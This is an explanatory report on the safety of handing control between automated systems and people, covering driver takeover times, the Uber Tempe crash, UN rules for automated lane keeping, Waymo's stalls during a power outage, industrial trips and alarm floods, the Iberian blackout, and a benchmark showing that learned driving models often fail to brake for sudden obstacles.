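Heavy traffic delayed drivers by almost a second, while a phone conversation delayed them by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, perhaps because people can talk and still watch the road. The reading figures come from the second experiment, where there was no urgent danger, so reading may not account for the whole difference. Some drivers also take much longer than average. The older readers' times had a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, so someone two standard deviations slower than average would need 8 seconds.

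Drivers with more warning take longer to respond, which uses up part of the extra time. In another experiment in the review, they responded in 2.1 seconds when given 3 seconds of warning and in 3.5 seconds when given 11. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulator study with warnings of 4 to 10 seconds, cites an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in takeover time for each extra second of warning. Drivers may also mistake a much earlier request for a false alarm and ignore it.

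The danger continues after the driver's first control input. Liang and colleagues found an average gap of 6 seconds between the warning times researchers recommended and the takeover times those researchers had measured. In one study, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below the study's chosen limit. Adding the average takeover time gives 6.7 seconds, close to the 7 seconds used in many experiments. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) tested a 7-second warning at three traffic densities while drivers did memory tasks of varying difficulty. Earlier researchers had found that 7 seconds leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

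Recordings from real roads also show the danger continuing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers from driver assistance systems that a person must supervise at all times. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the one in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some narrowing of the gap is unavoidable, because a car keeps closing on the one ahead until its brakes take effect.

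### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

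| Seconds to impact | What the software classified the pedestrian as | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her for the first time, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Software predicts that she will stay where she is |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Software predicts that she is stationary or moving along the next lane |
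| 2.6 | Bicycle | Software still predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 1.0 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds and the software begins to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |
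| 0 | | Impact at 63 km/h |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. If braking within the software's limit of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the crash when the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

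Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. When the software recognised the emergency, the car therefore needed about 21 metres to stop and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Full braking after a 0.2-second delay would still have cut the impact speed to about 23 km/h. By the end of the one-second delay, the car was only about 3.5 metres from the point of impact.

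Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic emergency brake, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which system's commands took priority when they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With its brake active, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the brake's performance, but a British test centre also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

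An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for the operator to stop the car. An average driver would have needed 2.7 seconds to take over, plus the equivalent of 1.1 seconds to brake, so the alert had to come at least 3.8 seconds before impact. The software did not yet predict a collision at that point, but it could have alerted the operator to an object in the road that it kept failing to identify. Under the decision rule for doubtful warnings, such an alert requires far less certainty than hard braking, because a false alert only makes the operator glance at the road.

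The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak oversight of operators. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber later let Volvo's emergency brake work alongside its own software, and changed that software to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

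### The hardest moments with the least practice

The operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the problem with such a job 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about the automatic control of industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. These include taking over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

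Manual control skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use. And an operator who has not been controlling the plant doesn't know its current state in enough detail to act quickly. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

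Monitoring an automatic system does not keep people ready to take over. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so the operator takes over when the fault is already severe.

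Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or having them practise on simulators. The more reliable the automation, the more training its operators may need. She argues against relying on people when failures develop within seconds. Systems that can fail this quickly need a reliable automatic response, and she says nobody should build them if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

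Bainbridge's argument rests on studies of trained operators, but car drivers usually have no training in takeovers. Drivers notice many problems by themselves. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou examined, the driver began to act before the system switched off. But the recordings cover only takeovers, so they cannot show how often drivers failed to act when they should have.

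### The ten-second rule

Rules for cars that let the driver stop watching the road must allow for a driver who responds late or not at all. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The system asks the driver to resume driving by issuing a transition demand, which combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must escalate the demand and add vibration if it has not already done so.

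After demanding that the driver take over, the system keeps driving. If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, it may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre". After a severe failure, it may begin one immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights and comes to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It should choose the least risky stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.

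For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if nobody responds. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the demand has to come at least 524 metres ahead. For an unexpected event, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less than ten seconds.

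The regulation therefore does not rely on the driver to prevent a collision. The car must be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself at any speed it operates at. If it would need to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, it must begin an emergency manoeuvre, whether or not the driver has responded.

The system must also check beforehand that the driver is available, by looking for at least two signs in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it cannot find them, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. The car's screens stop showing films when the demand begins, but a phone like the one in Tempe would keep playing.

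A newer UN regulation extends the rules to vehicles with no driver to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of the participating countries do so.

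In April 2026, Britain proposed an explanatory note on how vehicles should respond to instructions from police and other road safety officials (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). Some systems could transfer control to a "fallback user", a person ready to take over, and manufacturers could also use remote intervention or let the official drive. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the regulation in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warned against underestimating the demands on people who supervise such systems. Regulation No. 157 may also change, since the Council of the EU listed amendments to it among the proposals for the June meeting.

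### Remote help and the San Francisco power failure

When nobody in the car can take over, only a remote assistant can help. In Waymo's service, assistants respond to the car's queries while the car does the driving. They can judge an ambiguous scene, though one misjudged a scene in Austin. They are little help in the last seconds before a crash. A car at 20 metres per second travels 54 metres in the 2.7 seconds that an average driver needs to take over, and a remote assistant needs more time to receive the pictures and work out where the car is. Remote help therefore suits a car that has stopped or can safely wait.

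On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. At junctions with dark traffic lights, Waymo's cars stop and take turns with other traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but some asked a remote assistant for confirmation first. So many asked at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

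The local transport authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This figure may count some cars more than once, because Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power failure. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but would not say how many cars it has for each remote assistant.

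A simple model shows how a service with spare capacity can fail like this. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help every two hours, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer. Ten assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and the cars send only 500. Then the lights go out, and each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, so a queue forms. It stops growing when 300 cars are moving, since they send 1,200 requests an hour, which the assistants can just keep up with. The other 700 cars are waiting, each for about 35 minutes. Doubling the number of assistants would still leave 400 cars waiting.

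Keeping up would take about 34 assistants, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each moving car sent only one request an hour, the original ten assistants could keep up. Waymo's remedy reduces requests by sending the whole fleet information about power failures, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer checks.

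A fleet may also lose the connection its cars need to reach remote assistants, in which case adding more assistants would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.

Each stopped car was in little danger, but together the cars blocked roads that other people needed in an emergency. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on where the car stops and how many others stop at the same time. A car that needs advice about a junction should request it before arriving and, if no answer comes, wait where others can pass. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups.

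### Acting while asking

In both Tempe and San Francisco, the machine delayed its own response while a person had the chance to act. Waiting uses up the time left to avoid the harm, so a machine should start protecting people as soon as it requests help. Slowing gently gives the driver more time to respond. For the car in the earlier examples, the table shows how long the driver has before the car must brake at 8 m/s² to stop in time, with and without slowing at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request.

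| Distance to the obstacle | If the car keeps its speed | If the car slows gently |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.75 s | 2.7 s |
| 80 m | 2.75 s | 4.8 s |
| 100 m | 3.75 s | No limit, since the car stops by itself |

At 80 metres, a car that stays at 72 km/h gives the average driver just enough time to take over, and many drivers would respond too late. Slowing gently gives the driver two more seconds. If nobody has responded by then, the car brakes hard. If the request to take over turns out to be unnecessary, a driver who responds after 2.7 seconds finds the car travelling at 53 km/h and can speed up again.

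If a car loses contact with its assistant in the middle of a junction, it protects others better by driving slowly out of the junction than by stopping there, so the protective action need not be braking.

### When the machine and the person act at once

Automatic braking during a handover may work against a driver who decides to swerve, because braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. In a standard approximation, a car braking at a quarter of its limit keeps about 97% of its sideways grip, while one braking as hard as it can has almost none left. Early, gentle braking therefore leaves the driver nearly free to steer, and the conflict arises mainly with hard braking in the last second.

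Switching the automation off at the driver's first touch would avoid the conflict but could leave nobody steering. In the 2026 simulator study of 4- to 10-second warnings, pressing the brake pedal switched off the automation and gave the driver the steering as well, which is dangerous if the driver's hands are off the wheel.

Regulation No. 157 sets separate rules for each control. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes precedence, which is safe because both are slowing the car. Pressing a pedal triggers a transition demand but does not switch the system off unless the driver is also holding the steering wheel. The driver can always take over the steering with enough force, and the force needed depends on whether the system detects that the driver is attentive.

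During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching off automated driving until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. This protects a driver who wakes up and wrenches the wheel towards another car, but it could block a correct attempt to steer away if the sensors have detected a car that isn't there.

After the handover, the automatic emergency brake must remain available, and the system may reduce its steering assistance gradually. In Wang and Zhou's recordings, the time to collision often kept falling for about a second after drivers took over, which supports keeping the brake available. The car in Tempe had no such brake at any point in the handover.

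## Trips, emergency stops and alarm floods in industrial plants

A driver who takes over from an automated car has a few seconds to respond. The operator of a chemical plant may have half an hour or almost no time, depending on what has failed. Engineers therefore work out how much time each hazard allows before deciding whether a person can be part of the response.

### Process safety time

*Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial plants, defines the term as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

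Suppose a pipeline is filling a petrol tank with a surface area of 300 square metres at 10 cubic metres a minute. The level rises 1 metre in 30 minutes, or 1 centimetre in 18 seconds. The operators plan to stop the flow when the petrol is 1 metre below the overflow point, but the level gauge sticks just before then. The process safety time, which here is the time until the tank overflows if nobody stops the flow, is 30 minutes.

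| Minutes after the gauge sticks | Distance below the overflow point | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 cm | The flow should stop but continues |
| 6 | 80 cm | A separate sensor sounds an alarm |
| 24 | 20 cm | A trip starts to close the inlet valve |
| 30 | 0 cm | Petrol overflows |

The trip can use only the last 6 minutes. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, distinguishes this period from the longer process safety time, but *Verifying SIF Response Time*, a handbook from the software company Cenosco, calls the shorter period the "process safety time". An engineer who confused the two periods here could choose a valve that takes five times too long to close.

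Guidance from InstMC, Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control, sets the condition that the trip must meet:

t_sensor + t_logic + t_valve < T − t_error

T is the process safety time, counted here from the trip point, and t_error is the delay from a slight error in the sensor's setting. The response times must be those at the end of the equipment's service life, because it can slow down with age. If the valve closes in 60 seconds when new and gets 3% slower each year, it takes 78 seconds after ten years. With 10 seconds for the sensor and 1 for the logic, the trip takes 89 seconds. A sensor error of 2 centimetres adds another 36 seconds, which leaves a margin of 235 seconds out of 360.

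An operator has 18 minutes between the alarm and the trip to notice the alarm, confirm it and have someone close a valve. A common industry rule of thumb is to rely on an operator only if at least ten minutes are available. If the petrol flowed in five times as fast, the operator would have less than 4 minutes, and the trip would have only 72 seconds, which is less than it needs. The designer would then have to lower the trip point or buy a faster valve.

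Some failures develop too quickly for a person to respond. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites industry guidance that a furnace that loses its flame can accumulate a dangerous amount of fuel in under ten seconds.

A tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed in December 2005, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. According to an analysis published by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the tank's gauge had stuck so often that staff timed the filling with alarm clocks. The alarms relied on the same gauge, so they effectively failed when it stuck. The last protection was a separate high-level switch, which was in the wrong position. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that one recommendation after the accident was to use a high-integrity system to prevent such overflows.

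### How a trip works

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It has its own sensors, so a stuck gauge in the control system cannot disable it.

With several sensors, designers have to decide how many must agree before the system trips. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being stuck low, so that it misses a real danger, and a 1% chance of being stuck high, so that it reports one that isn't there. If the sensors fail independently, the chances for the whole system are:

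| The system trips if | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports a danger | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors do | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-out-of-three rule is the only one in the table that makes both errors much rarer. It also lets technicians test one sensor while the other two protect the plant. The redesigned MCAS in the Boeing 737 MAX can switch off when its two sensors disagree because pilots can fly without it, but an overfilling tank still needs protection when a sensor fails.

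The sensors are not fully independent in practice, since a technician may calibrate all three wrongly. If one failure in 20 affects all three at once, the chance of missing a danger rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Designers sometimes combine different types of sensor for this reason.

When enough sensors agree, the logic cuts the power to the inlet valve. The power holds the valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if a cable breaks. The trip then latches, meaning the valve stays closed even when the level falls. Without the latch, the valve would reopen, the tank would refill to the limit, and the cycle would repeat while the gauge was still broken. An operator has to reset the trip by hand after finding the cause. The reset only permits the valve to open, and opening it takes a second action.

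### The probability that a trip fails

A trip may sit unused for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until a test or an emergency. For a single device, engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand as

PFD = λT/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that only a test reveals, and T is the time between tests. The division by two reflects that a hidden failure starts, on average, halfway between tests. If a valve sticks open once in about 33 years (λ = 0.03 per year) and technicians test it every year, its PFD is 0.015. A sensor with a λ of 0.01 adds 0.005, and logic with a λ of 0.001 adds 0.0005. The complete trip therefore fails in about 2% of emergencies.

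IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, sorts trips that are rarely needed into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

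The trip in the example reaches level 1. Replacing its sensor with three that vote would lower its total probability of failing when needed only from 0.0205 to about 0.0156, because the valve causes most of the failures. Testing the valve every three months instead of every year would bring the total to just under 0.01, which is in the range of level 2, though the standard also sets requirements for design and backup components. If the filling controls failed once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 490 years with annual valve tests and once in 1,080 years with quarterly ones.

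The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and leaves the device working. According to the JRC analysis, the Buncefield switch was in the wrong position because the company that installed and maintained it did not understand how it worked. A calculation based on failure rates would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

### Emergency stops and collaborative robots

A trip responds only to what its sensors measure, while a person can press an emergency stop for any reason. The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives the emergency stop priority over every operating mode, which matters most during cleaning or repair, when guards may be open and people are close to the moving parts.

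Anyone present may press the emergency stop button, including a visitor, who may be the only person to see that a sleeve has caught in the machine. Under the decision rule for uncertain warnings, even a slight suspicion justifies pressing it, because a needless stop does much less harm than an injury. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, because a colleague may still be inside, out of sight of the person at the button.

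Some machines stop more quickly or safely if the power is not cut at once. A heavy grinding wheel can coast for a long time, so its emergency stop may first use the motor as a brake and then cut the power. A lifting magnet has to keep its power, or it will drop its load.

A collaborative robot, which works beside people without a fence, can respond to someone approaching before anyone has to press a button, for example by monitoring their distance. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second towards someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25. The robot must begin to stop when they are 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor errors. At a quarter of the speed, with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, that distance falls from 0.89 to 0.36 metres. The robot can slow down as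 the person comes closer and stop only if they come closer still. It may also resume by itself once they have left, because the sensors that stopped it can confirm that the area is clear.

Another method allows contact but limits the robot's force. ISO's technical specification for collaborative robots suggests a limit of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, for a hand trapped against something. Limits vary by body part, and they do not make a robot holding a knife safe.

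### Alarm floods

Trips and emergency stops leave many failures for control room operators to handle. The operators rely on alarms, and a single failure can set off hundreds.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators tried to keep production going for about five hours. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was closed while the control system showed it as open, and the displays gave no overview of the process. Liquid built up behind the valve and eventually entered a flare system meant for gas. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, and the cloud exploded at 13:23, injuring 26 people.

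According to HSE's investigation report, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. Of the 2,040 alarms in the system, 87% were high priority, so the priorities were little help in deciding which to deal with first. HSE concluded that the operators should have shut the unit down.

A similar alarm flood preceded a fire at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. After a leak that morning, the operators shut down a unit that treated naphtha, a petrol-like liquid. This left the tower that separates crude oil into products with only one outlet for its naphtha. That evening the outlet could not keep up, and an operator sent the excess to an idle gas plant. From there the naphtha overflowed into a drum that supplied fuel gas to the furnaces. Two workers drained the drum onto the ground, probably believing that it held a non-flammable solution,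 and both died when the vapour caught fire.

Naphtha began to enter the drum at about 18:09 and reached the first furnace 11 minutes later. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 18:10, but the control room did not radio the workers outside until 18:17, and the console received 55 alarms in between. Under the ten-minute rule of thumb, the refinery could just about have relied on an operator to respond, but only if the operator had nothing else to do.

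EEMUA calls 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset "hard to cope with" and more than 100 "definitely excessive". The alarm standard of ISA (2016), an international society of automation engineers, defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in ten minutes for one operator. It recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days, and suggests making about 80% of alarms low priority and about 5% high.

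The Toledo console was in flood for nearly 12 hours before the fire and recorded 3,712 alarms, but it had met ISA's targets in most months of 2022. The flood target allows one per cent of a month, which is more than 7 hours, so a console can meet it even if it is in flood for nearly all of a single shift. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the CSB asks ISA to add targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate. According to the CSB, the refinery's new owner now analyses floods daily and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

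### Reducing the number of alarms

ISA's standard describes several ways to reduce unnecessary alarms. A deadband stops an alarm from repeating while a measurement hovers around its limit. With a limit of 80% and a deadband of 5 points, the alarm can sound again only after the level has dropped below 75%. A delay also reduces repeats by ignoring brief peaks. Shelving lets an operator silence a known alarm for a set time. State-based alarming silences alarms that don't matter in the plant's current condition, such as a low-flow alarm on a switched-off pump.

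Deadbands and delays may not have made the Toledo alarm flood manageable enough for the operators to prevent or stop the overflow, though the CSB believes they would have. By the CSB's own figures, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources between 17:30 and 18:45, or 102 every ten minutes. Six of the sources produced almost half of them. If those six had sounded only once each, the console would still have received about 55 alarms every ten minutes, and it would have received 27 if all 203 had sounded only once.

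State-based alarming could have removed more alarms, but perhaps the wrong ones. The operators considered the gas plant out of service, so a rule that silenced alarms from idle units would have silenced the two high-level alarms on the tower through which the naphtha was overflowing. In fact, an operator shelved both by hand. The most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel drum, which pointed to the cause. It sounded 22 times in one minute, but the CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve that fed the overflow stayed open until 18 minutes after the fire started.

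The evidence for these methods comes mainly from engineering guidance and accident reports. The Toledo refinery already used shelving, priorities and some state-based alarming, so having these tools does not show that they will work in an emergency. A better test would be to replay a recorded alarm flood in a simulator and measure how long operators take to find the cause with and without each method, though the refinery had no simulator for its crude oil tower.

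### Shutdowns that spread a failure

A trip protects one piece of equipment by disconnecting it, which can make conditions worse for the rest of the system. On 28 April 2025, such disconnections caused a blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal that affected more than 50 million people.

Power lines that carry little current tend to push the voltage up. Generators can counteract this by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so when a plant produced less or disconnected, it also did less to hold the voltage down. Generators had protective trips that disconnected them when the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of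 a Blackout* give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across much of the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Trips near Badajoz disconnect 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Trips in several provinces disconnect another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
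| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each trip raised the voltage for the generators that were still connected. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second later. Operators could have lowered the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of the available capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was not enough time for staff to switch on the rest by hand.

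The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but did not help. They disconnect customers when generation falls short, which is the usual threat to a grid. When the voltage is too high, disconnecting customers tends to raise it further because it takes load off the lines.

Some generators disconnected at voltages lower than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. But even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The expert panel recommends keeping the grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, switching reactors automatically and checking generators' trip settings. It also wants small solar installations to stay connected through short periods of high voltage.

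Staying connected for longer helps the grid but puts a plant's equipment at more risk, and a generator with a burnt-out transformer may be out of service for months. The owner would pay for that damage, while the cost of a blackout falls on everyone, so owners will tend to choose settings that trip too early, which is a reason for a regulator to set the limits. Lowering the grid's maximum voltage is preferable where possible, because it widens the margin without exposing generators to more risk.

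### What counts as a safe state

Each disconnected generator in Spain was in a safe state by its owner's standards, but the harm came from many machines entering that state at once, as with the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco. Even a single shutdown can cause harm if other equipment depends on the machine.

Shutting down the leaking unit at Toledo was justified, since nearly 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped there without catching fire. But the shutdown removed an outlet that the crude oil tower relied on, and the tower's pressure was above its alarm limit for about eight hours. By 15:00 the pressure had been high enough to open safety valves eight times. Managers discussed shutting the tower down that afternoon but decided against it, and nobody told the night shift which options managers had considered.

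Some plants, like the two-legged robot that would collapse without power, are safe only while part of their equipment keeps running. After a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat at first, so something has to keep cooling it. The crude oil tower at Toledo had an intermediate state called circulation, in which operators stopped the feed but kept oil moving through the tower, with the furnace at a lower temperature. This avoided the disturbance of a full shutdown and gave operators time to find the fault.

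The refinery's new procedure specifies the conditions under which operators must put the tower into circulation or shut it down, so they no longer have to make that judgement during an alarm flood. The CSB calculates that on the day of the fire, these conditions would have required operators to do one or the other before noon, more than six hours before the two men died.

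## Road vehicles in the last seconds before a crash and after it

The Toledo refinery's new procedure specifies when operators must shut the tower down, and a car's automatic brake follows a threshold that an engineer can look up. Many newer driving programs have no such threshold. They learn from recordings of human drivers, which contain few emergencies because drivers seldom have to brake hard. A program can therefore do well in ordinary traffic and still fail to brake when a pedestrian appears two seconds ahead.

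### Do learned driving models react?

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) tested six such programs in this situation. Four are vision-language-action models, built from AI models that interpret images and text, and two are world-action models, built from models that generate video. All six take in camera images and return the path the car should follow for at least the next four seconds.

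The team took real scenes recorded at 5 to 40 km/h and drew a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the recorded car's path. They placed this object where the front of the recorded car was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, so a car that drove on as recorded would hit it. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Each model then planned one path for the original scene and one for the edited scene, using the same random seed, so any difference between the paths came from the object.

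The table gives the share of planned paths that were safe with the object two seconds ahead. A safe path causes no collision within four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the road. NAVSIM is a public set of driving scenes. The second set and the Alpamayo models both come from the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
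| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 37.8% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Nvidia | 36.2% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 14.6% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 18.9% | 23.5% | 32.6% |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Even in the best result with pedestrians, 62% of paths were unsafe. NAVSIM lacks some of the cameras that the Alpamayo models expect, and both models did worse there with crossing pedestrians but better with stationary cars. When the four weaker models failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the speed at contact by less than 2 km/h on average. In about a third of AutoVLA's scenes with a crossing pedestrian, the two planned paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

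Full braking would have stopped the car in time in every scene except some of those with half a second left before impact, and leaving those out hardly changed the results. A car at 40 km/h that brakes at once needs to slow at only 2.8 m/s², about a third of what its brakes can do on a dry road, to stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds.

A standard object detector found 99.3% of the drawn objects, which suggests that they were realistic enough for the models to recognise, though not perfectly realistic. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested three of the models on unedited images with a real stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed reported to the model. With one second or less left before the collision, none of the planned paths was safe.

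The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, which shows where the failure occurs. For most of the inserted pedestrians, the text changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing down or stopping, but most of the paths still did not brake enough. When the team replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with an order to stop immediately, the share of paths without a collision rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of the paths still ended in a collision. The same replacement changed Alpamayo 2's results by less than 3 points. An operator who reads "stop for the pedestrian" in a log of this reasoning therefore cannot assume that the car is stopping.

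When the inserted car was stationary, Alpamayo 1.5 described it that way in only a third of cases. It more often wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were in moving traffic.

More training on ordinary driving weakened ReCogDrive's reactions to a sudden obstacle. Over three stages of training, its score for normal driving rose from 84 to 91. At speeds below 20 km/h, its gain in safety when a stationary car appeared two seconds ahead fell from 10 points to 3.

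A small amount of training on edited scenes greatly improved ReCogDrive's responses. In some scenes, the correct response was to brake to a stop a metre before the object. In others, the object was beside the path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any pasted figure. After this training, seeing the object made about 41% more paths safe, compared with 0.5% before, and the score for normal driving barely changed. The model also braked for animals, which were not in the training scenes. On the real images of stationary vehicles, safe paths rose from 7% to 54%.

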